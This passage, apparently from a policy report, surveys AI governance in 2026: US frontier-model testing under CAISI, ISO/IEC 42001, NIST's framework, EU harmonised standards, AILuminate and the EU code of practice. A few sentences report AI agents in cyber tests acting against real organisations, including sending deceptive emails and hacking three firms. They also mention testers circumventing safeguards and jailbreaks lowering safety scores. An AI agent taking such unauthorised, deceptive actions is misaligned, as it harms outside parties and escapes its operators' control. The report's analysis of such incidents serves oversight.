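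*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create classified tests of cyber skills and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials. Because the label depends only on cyber skills, a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not get it.

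The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a company ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. But 30 days is a maximum, so two days of access would also fit the order.

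Under Section 3(c), this part of the order can't be read to authorize compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The section doesn't remove the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls, which became relevant within weeks.

The order doesn't mention CAISI by name. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is one of several officials the three lead agencies must consult.

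### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete and went through it with companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The White House did not publish the text, so outsiders know about it from the order and from leaks, mainly those reported in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

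| Matter | In the June order | Reported contents of the August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber skills | Closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and a national-security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
| Condition of the model | Under development | As close to ready for launch as possible |
| Who reviews it | The NSA's director decides the threshold | Officials from several parts of the administration |
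| Security during review | Confidentiality and protection against insiders | High-security settings, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Government and developers choose them together | Names not public |
| What follows a bad result | Not stated | Not public |

Nolan took the limits on employees to mean that a company's staff might have less access to its model during the review. That would be a gain if true, because companies use powerful models internally before release, and one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased. But testers who receive only an almost finished model can't prevent an accident during its development.

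The White House never fully explained the secrecy. The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios only that "just because things are unclassified" the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the motive was national security, avoiding outside advice, or something else.

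There is a good case for keeping parts of the testing framework secret, because detailed test questions could help an attacker and a developer who knew the exact threshold could aim just below it. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts this but argues that the government could withhold those details and publish the rest, such as the definition of a covered model. That seems right, since it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which officials conduct a review or how a company can appeal.

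Smaller developers objected that their largest competitors had seen rules that they hadn't. According to Forlini, some smaller companies attended the August meeting, but one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, had the most to complain about, because the framework apparently leaves their models out and they didn't know whether they could submit one anyway. They feared that customers would switch to closed models that looked "government-approved".

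Excluded developers also benefit, since they can release a model without a month's wait. Exclusion is a larger problem for security, because the framework also leaves out open-weight releases from Chinese companies, which are among the models that worry Washington most. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, had cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. People who run GLM-5.2 on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Because of this weakest-link problem, reviewing US models may give defenders a few months' head start, but it can't keep such abilities from attackers for long.

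By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for publication of the White House framework for testing AI models, as Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What the testing has changed

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement doesn't specify how many were done before release or how many led a company to change anything.

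A few fixes are public. CyberScoop reported that government testers found a way around Anthropic's safeguards so serious that the company rebuilt the safeguard system rather than patch it. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, and said it had fixed them within one business day. These cases are good evidence of changed behaviour, although they come from the companies' own accounts. British testers also worked with Anthropic, so it is unclear how much credit belongs to CAISI. The companies might have found the same flaws themselves later, but perhaps only after an attacker had found them.

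There is less evidence from more recent models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's document on its mid-2026 models, Mythos and Fable, list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies didn't list or that were classified.

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter on 30 June. He argued that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

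The pause was narrower than the news reports suggested. The centre's publication list at NIST shows that it has since released assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) and guidance on preparing for AI incidents. The list includes no new assessment devoted to a US model, but the last one seems to be the December 2024 report on o1, so the centre had already gone 18 months without publishing one when the order to stop came.

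The Kimi K3 report shows that the centre could publish more. Its main findings give average scores for the best US models without naming them, and there is no obvious reason why a yearly report couldn't do the same for all the models the centre has tested. Such a report could also count the serious flaws found before release and the share that companies fixed.

### A centre without a permanent head

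CAISI lost two leaders in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in charge. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

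The centre also had little influence on the biggest decisions of the summer. In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. CAISI seems to have tested the model at issue only days earlier, but Transformer reports that the results mattered little. The outcome depended more on a struggle among senior officials, business leaders and the president's former AI adviser.

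By November the office had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name changed after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill explained in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

In a more important but informal change, the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report to one of its offices, according to two former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders cannot detect a softened finding while the centre publishes nothing on individual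 US models.

In late June a House committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including a loan. The bill would protect the centre from a hostile administration better than a memorandum can, but companies still wouldn't have to follow the centre's advice.

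### Can a company really refuse?

Critics say the arrangement is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray made a milder version of this argument in June, saying that when most large companies join a voluntary scheme, customers and courts may begin to treat it as the normal standard of care, and a company that stays out may face pressure or reputational damage. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, asked whether officials would use the review period to extract concessions.

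The events of June and July give this worry a factual basis. The government took two of Anthropic's models off the market and worked with the company on their security before allowing them back. It then delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Any developer could reasonably conclude from this that handing a model over early was safer.

Defenders can reply by pointing to section 3(c) and the absence of any penalty for staying out. Companies also have their own reasons to take part. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the agreements as a way to combine the company's experience with government expertise on national security and to build public trust. Free testing by people with access to secret intelligence is also useful to a company worried about spies and hackers.

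The Anthropic case also supports the critics' argument less than it first appears to. Anthropic had been a testing partner since 2024, and the government still restricted its models. The case shows that the government can stop a release, but not that it punishes companies for refusing a test. There is no public example of a large US developer that refused a test and faced consequences for it, perhaps because none has wanted to take the risk.

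The testing is therefore mostly voluntary in law but not very voluntary in practice, at least for the largest developers. The pressure comes from powers outside the framework, which officials can use without publishing a standard or explaining what a company must do to satisfy them. A published licensing rule would be stricter, but a company could at least read it and challenge a decision in court. In late September six companies signed another voluntary pact with the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the pact.

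### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary access and has no power to block a release. But it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, by Transformer's count, and it has continued to publish. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos in April 2026 attracted interest from other governments, Britain's technology secretary said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). UK AISI has also disclosed, in an incident report, that AI agents acted against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. Nolan counts 19 unauthorised actions, including deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Thorough testing can itself cause harm if the test environment is poorly contained.

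### Security threats and little else

The US tests cover a narrow set of dangers. Since 2025, CAISI's remit has centred on cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the 2026 order narrowed the focus further, to cyber skills. The remit also includes one social harm, "malign foreign influence", but only when it comes from adversaries' AI systems. A Chinese chatbot that misled US voters would therefore clearly fall within the remit, but a US chatbot that did the same might not.

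This choice has advantages because testers can check in a few days whether a model can break into a simulated network, and classified knowledge helps them. They can't run a similar test for the combined effect of slightly overconfident answers, which depends on how many people use the model, what they ask, and what answers they get from other companies' chatbots.

Even a perfect test of each model before release would miss harm that arises when several models make similar errors. Suppose five chatbots each give a one-sided answer to a disputed medical question 3 per cent of the time. A tester might reasonably pass each one. But if all five err in the same direction, a patient who consults a second chatbot to check the first gets less protection than the low error rate suggests.

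The agreements allow the centre to assess models after release, and it already compares models from different companies on cyber tasks. It could use the same access to compare the models' mistakes on medical or political questions, but neither its remit nor the executive order includes that task.

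## Technical standards for AI

Government testers examine a few very capable models for a few severe dangers, but technical standards can cover more ordinary products, such as hiring software that rejects the same applicants at many companies. A technical standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets requirements or guidance for a product or process. Companies usually follow standards by choice, although a contract or law can make it expensive not to.

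### How a standard is made

Most international AI standards come from a joint committee of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. A member typically proposes a new standard, and the others vote on whether to start work. A group of experts then writes drafts, and the wider committee comments on them. To pass, a near-final draft needs support from two-thirds of the committee's voting members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The process often takes about three years.

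Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. They publish a finished draft for public comment, then their national members hold a formal vote and the standard is ratified. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

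An expert normally takes part by joining a national standards body, often for a fee. The body's "mirror committee" decides how the country votes. A company with offices in five countries can therefore join five mirror committees. EU law gives a place, and some funding, to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote.

### Processes and limits

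Some standards set a limit that a laboratory can test, such as the amount of lead that may come out of a toy's paint. A management standard requires the toymaker to put someone in charge of paint safety, write a procedure, keep records and review them regularly. A well-run factory that sets its own lead limit too high could meet the management standard even though its toys fail the laboratory test.

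An AI product standard might require a face-recognition system to confuse two strangers less than once in 10,000 attempts on a specified test. A management standard would require the developer to decide what error rate it can accept and check that the system stays below that rate. Other standards, such as the C2PA specification for recording where an image came from, only help products work together.

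Standards bodies tend to prefer rules about process. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired Europe's AI standards committee, told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that this can make outcomes harder to enforce (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published the best-known AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It applies to any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI. The organisation has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, decide how to treat them, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It also has to assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and suppliers, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

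A company that wants ISO certification hires an outside certification body, because ISO doesn't certify anyone itself. The body's auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether staff follow the documented procedures. The auditors return every year for a smaller check and every three years for a full one.

The certificate shows that the company has a working system for managing AI risks. Auditors examine that system but don't have to test the company's models, so the certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose two firms sell identical medical chatbots that give dangerous advice once in 200 answers. One might judge this unacceptable and withdraw its chatbot while the other documents its reasons and keeps selling, and both could keep their certificates. The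 certificate may also cover only one product or department, so a buyer needs to read its scope.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. In July 2026 it announced that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no test for whether an agent stays inside its test environment, so the incidents do not necessarily mean that the auditors made a mistake.

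### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is free, voluntary guidance, and NIST offers no certificate for following it. It has four functions, which a hospital using AI to decide which patients to see first might apply like this:

- **Govern:** The hospital decides who is responsible for the system and who can switch it off.
- **Map:** It works out what the system is for, whom it could harm and where it might fail.
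- **Measure:** It tests how often the system misses urgent cases, and whether it misses more of them in some groups.
- **Manage:** It decides which problems matter most, fixes them or stops using the system, and keeps watching.

The framework divides these functions into 72 desired results. By design, it sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a hospital that misses 1 per cent of urgent cases and one that misses 5 per cent could both be following it.

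NIST's July 2024 supplement on generative AI comes closer to addressing cumulative harm. Its 12 risks include damage to the quality of public information and "homogenization", meaning outputs become too alike. But its suggestions are for individual organisations, and no single organisation can measure how alike everyone's outputs have become. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation from the framework, which would take out one of the cumulative harms it covers.

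Organisations don't have to register to use the framework, so it is hard to tell how many do. Its clearest influence is on state law. In Texas, a company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows the framework's generative AI supplement or a similar framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a comparable defence to companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. These laws give companies a reason to adopt the guidance, but disproving a company's claim to follow it is still much harder than making the claim.

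### Europe's standards and the law

The EU AI Act gives standards a much stronger role. It sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and education, and leaves the technical details to standards. For example, the Act requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but gives no figure.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write technical standards for AI, and revised the request in 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which they set up in 2021, is responsible for the work. The request covers subjects such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. General-purpose models have a separate code of practice.

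Once the committee finishes a standard, the Commission checks it against the law. If the standard passes, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal as a "harmonised" standard, and companies that follow it gain a legal presumption of conformity.

A developer of hiring software could follow the harmonised standards, assess its own product, put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. Most high-risk systems need no outside assessor. The company may comply another way, but then it has to show that its method is good enough. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and a regulator can still challenge it with evidence.

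### Why the standards were late

The Commission originally wanted the standards in the spring of 2025. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a dispute over whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the European quality management standard delayed work on that standard by more than a year. An expert on the committee said large US technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001.

The European Commission eventually ruled out ISO/IEC 42001. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that the standard's basic understanding of risk differed from the AI Act's. The standard covers risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the standard's definition could weigh harm to job applicants against lost profit.

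The disagreement was substantive, so the argument was probably worth having. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that companies were also delaying the work on purpose. They offered no direct evidence, and there were other reasons for delay. The committee was writing standards to protect fundamental rights, while earlier harmonised standards had dealt mostly with physical safety. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail in the technical requirements.

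CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that by late 2025 the Commission was calling the standards "long-overdue". To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC allowed a draft to go straight to publication after a favourable public enquiry, without the usual formal vote, and assigned small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. This saves months, but it leaves less time for a trade union or consumer group to object.

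### The new deadlines

The EU then postponed the law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), cites the delayed standards as one reason why complying had become harder than expected. The rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

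The first of the standards, EN 18286, was ready shortly after the Omnibus. It sets out a quality management system for providers of high-risk AI, so it is mainly another management standard, though it was written to fit the Act. A European standard has no special legal effect until the Commission lists it, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) was premature when it announced in July that the standard "changes everything". The Commission listed it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

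As of late 2026, a company can get a presumption of conformity for its quality management system more than a year before the law requires such a system. When EN 18286 came out, the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping had not yet been published. Those standards will include more requirements for how the product itself must behave.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Omnibus gave Brussels more time without fixing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems. People who want stricter rules can also object, because job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection. It would have been unfair to penalise companies for missing requirements that nobody had spelled out, but companies that help write the standards may have learned that slow work can postpone the law.

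### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members, and its code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources, and found 143 people who said they were members or whom others named as members.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
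| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees. Most corporate members worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for US ones.

The count is useful but incomplete. The Commission said at the time that there were more than 200 experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives over 300. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some groups advertise their membership more than others. That seems doubtful, since a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to mention the committee on LinkedIn.

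The Commission first accepted that industry had a majority, and defended this by saying that standards need technical expertise. In February 2026 it cited an internal survey from 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey results are on a platform that the public can't see.

The two sides may be describing much the same committee and differing mainly over who counts as independent. Corporate Europe Observatory counts 24 consultants as part of the industry group. If they are moved out of it, 62 per cent of the committee's members are not from companies. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who is paying, and consultants don't have to disclose their clients publicly.

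Headcounts also don't show how much each person does. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work but at most five wrote the standards. Another expert saw people from seven countries make very similar points, then realised they all had the same manager. A Microsoft employee led Ireland's delegation, although delegates must present their national committee's agreed position.

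The standards bodies and the Commission reply that they have done more than usual to include others. A representative of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, which publishes ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the start.

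Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, a decision dated 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission does review the substance of the standards. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

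The fate of ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the best evidence on whether industry controls the outcome. Large companies wanted the standard and lost, which suggests that the Commission's final check matters. It is weaker evidence about the many smaller choices in a draft, which officials may not notice and companies are well placed to influence.

### Can a committee decide how much bias is acceptable?

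Engineers can agree on how to measure bias more easily than on how much of it to allow. One example of a numerical limit is the "four-fifths rule" in US federal guidelines from 1978. Regulators generally treated a hiring test as suspect if one group's pass rate was below 80 per cent of the highest group's. If half of male applicants pass and 42 per cent of female applicants do, the ratio is 84 per cent and the test is within the limit.

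Government agencies chose the 80 per cent threshold as a compromise. No experiment could have shown that 80 per cent is fair and 79 per cent is not. A standards committee that chose such a number would be making the same political decision with less public accountability.

The choice of fairness measure is also political, because a committee that picks one is deciding which errors matter more. Suppose a bank wants people with the same credit score to repay equally often, whatever their group. It also wants creditworthy people in every group to face the same chance of rejection, and uncreditworthy people the same chance of approval. In 2016 and 2017, computer scientists and statisticians proved that a system generally can't meet all these conditions when the groups repay at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly.

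The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards includes clear requirements and reproducible tests. A committee could satisfy both by specifying how to calculate a ratio and letting the company set the limit, but the standard would then have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could complete every required step and still sell a harmful system.

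A more defensible arrangement would have legislators or regulators set the limits and the committee specify the tests. Since 2023, New York City has required employers using automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, but it set no limit on the bias an audit may find. In a study published in 2024, researchers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell which employers were breaking the law, because some of the others may not have used such tools or may have decided that the law didn't apply to theirs.

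### Effects that add up across products

Even a good limit can fail if it applies to each product separately. Suppose applicants go through a CV screener, an online game and an automated video interview, each from a different vendor. Each tool passes 50 per cent of men and 42.5 per cent of women, a ratio of 85 per cent, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 125 men and about 77 women get through all three. The combined ratio is about 61 per cent, well below the four-fifths limit.

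The employer could detect this by checking the whole process, and under the 1978 guidelines, regulators were to look at the overall result first. But a vendor sees only its own stage, and the employer sees only its own applicants, so the employer can't tell that other employers' tools reject the same people.

A stricter limit on each product would still help. If every vendor in the example raised its ratio to 95 per cent, the combined ratio would rise to about 86 per cent. But a stricter limit wouldn't stop several employers' tools from making the same mistakes. These shared mistakes could become more common if developers all met the standard with the same data and recommended method.

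Standards could help researchers find such effects without setting a limit on them. If tools recorded their decisions in a common format, for instance, a regulator could combine data from several employers and count the people rejected by every one of them. The regulator would need legal access to the data, which a standards committee can't grant.

### MLCommons and shared safety tests

MLCommons, an industry consortium known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, offers something closer to a product standard. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots that covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate speech and unqualified advice on subjects such as health. The benchmark has 12,000 practice prompts and tests each model on another 12,000 that are kept hidden. AI evaluators then judge whether the model's answers break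 the benchmark's rules.

The grades run from Poor to Excellent, and most are based on a comparison with reference models. A Good chatbot breaks the rules about as often as the reference models do, a Very Good one less than half as often, and a Poor one more than three times as often. For an Excellent grade, fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers can be bad. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was graded Very Good, GPT-4o was graded Good, and no model was graded Excellent.

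The benchmark lets buyers compare products from different companies on the same test, which a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 can't do. Its hidden prompts also make it harder for developers to train a model to pass. But ordinary prompts give little idea of how a model will respond to someone trying to defeat its safeguards. When MLCommons added jailbreaks in a draft benchmark in October 2025, models' safety scores fell by roughly 20 percentage points on average.

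AILuminate also grades one product at a time. A chatbot graded Excellent could still give nearly 1,000 bad answers a day if people sent it a million hazardous prompts. Its grades don't cover providers that never submit to a test. MLCommons can test some models without their developers' help, but it can't keep a poor one off the market.

### What older management standards achieved

There is little direct evidence that any of these standards has reduced harm from AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) found that few firms had adopted formal AI standards. No known study has compared certified AI companies with similar uncertified ones over time. Older management standards are the best guide, and two of them, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment, closely resemble ISO/IEC 42001. Neither sets a limit on product defects or pollution.

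In 2010, David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 California companies, matching each one that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not and comparing their later outcomes. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The standard seems to have been good for business but to have had little effect on injuries, which it wasn't designed to prevent. The business gains may also partly reflect better managers, who are more likely to seek certification, because matching can't fully account for differences in management.

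A safety standard of the same type, OHSAS 18001, did more for workers. In a 2024 study, Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel found that US workplaces seeking certification already had fewer of some kinds of injury. Certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20 per cent compared with matched workplaces. This is encouraging for management standards in general, because the researchers measured an outcome and separated the effect of certification from the advantage that safer workplaces already had.

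The results for ISO 14001 are mixed. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined more than 3,000 US plants in 2005 and found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others. They controlled for each plant's past pollution and compliance record, and tried to correct for plants choosing whether to seek certification.

Allen Blackman (2012) reached a less favourable result using data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to get certified, perhaps to repair their reputations. Afterward, regulators fined certified plants about as often as similar uncertified ones. Blackman found no large, lasting improvement in compliance, although fines are a rough measure because inspectors miss many violations.

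The difference may come from how seriously companies take the standard and how closely regulators watch them. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found in 2011 that, among US plants with the same ISO 14001 certificate, those that had put the standard into daily practice improved more than those that had adopted it superficially.

The US emissions study would be hard to repeat for AI. Potoski and Prakash could do it because large American plants had to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they were certified. AI companies don't report comparable figures on harmful answers or wrongful rejections, so researchers would have no such data to compare before and after certification.

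An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives another reason for caution. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, much as companies choose and pay the bodies that certify them to ISO/IEC 42001. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when emissions were above it. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

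## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU has no harmonised standard yet for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, which describes one way for companies to meet their legal duties. Those duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, whether or not it signs the code.

The code is a form of co-regulation, so it should avoid the main weakness of the White House and Seoul commitments, which was that nobody could enforce them. But the European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, so there are only four months of evidence on whether the code avoids that weakness.

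### How the code was written

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, began the drafting in September 2024 with four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered safety, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divides into risk assessment, technical precautions and governance. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wrote the drafts.

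Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the code. They commented on three drafts, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

The first draft was mostly an outline. By the third draft, in March 2025, the text had grown to 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to the most advanced models. The European Commission (2025) told participants there to stop expecting key performance indicators, which would have let officials score a company on each commitment. The chairs strengthened the reporting duties instead. The final version has 12 commitments, 10 of them on safety.

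### Complaints from both sides

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that large developers had privileged access. The AI Office had invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs. Most other participants joined large online meetings, where they could submit written questions and vote for other people's questions.

The AI Act partly explains this, because it allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society may only "support the process". The chairs also needed to know what was technically possible, which the developers knew best. Still, the arrangement gave the companies that would have to follow the rules the best chance to argue for weaker ones.

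Companies complained, by contrast, that the text went beyond the law. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the chairs to avoid "significant expansions or divergences from the legal text". The provisions on outside evaluation illustrate the complaint. The Act's recitals mention "internal or independent external testing", which seems to allow a choice, but the code expects outside evaluators in most cases.

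The critics were right that the code is more demanding on that point, but it can't create legal duties. Its stated purpose, as quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, is to help providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". A company that thinks internal testing is enough can decline to sign the code and defend its own method to the AI Office.

Industry capture doesn't fully explain the results. Companies succeeded in removing the performance indicators and a compulsory assessment of discrimination, but not outside evaluators.

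### What the law requires and what the code adds

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

| Subject | Duty in the AI Act | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Describe the model for regulators and for companies that build on it | A standard form, and a 14-day limit for answering those companies |
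| Copyright | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Specific rules for collecting data, and a contact for complaints |
| Severe risks | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Four compulsory risks, a set procedure and a report to the AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Report them "without undue delay" | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Training data | Publish a summary of what the model learned from | Nothing, because the Commission wrote a separate template |

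Under the transparency chapter, signatories fill in a documentation form and keep it for the AI Office, which can ask to see it. The code encourages them to consider publishing the contents but doesn't require it.

Under the copyright chapter, signatories agree not to bypass paywalls when they collect text and images, and to exclude sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright. They also agree to follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automated crawlers may not copy. These commitments do not settle the question many authors most wanted answered, which is whether developers owe them money for training on their work.

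### From a cyber risk to a report

The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company has to do if, for example, it is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

Under the code, a company first writes a safety framework like those promised in Seoul. For cyber-attacks, it defines tiers of danger according to what a model can do. A model might reach one tier when it can find flaws in a small program, and the next when it can break into a defended company network without help. The tiers must be measurable, unlike those in many companies' own frameworks. The company also estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

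The company must assess the risk of cyber-attacks, which is one of the four compulsory risks. It writes scenarios, such as a gang using the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Then it looks at past incidents and what competing models can do, tests its own model, and estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be. Outside evaluators normally test the model too. The company can skip them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

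Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the model has reached the second tier, the company might let only approved security firms use its hacking abilities, then repeat the whole assessment to see whether other users can get around the restriction. It must not release the model until it judges the risk acceptable. California's law contains no such duty. But the company still chooses its own tiers, which is also a weakness of the Seoul commitments.

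Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report with its test results, safeguards and reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The report is due by the day of release, although the code allows a delay of up to 15 business days in some cases. The release doesn't need the Office's approval, so the public could be using the model before an official has read the report. For its most capable models, the company generally sends an update every six months.

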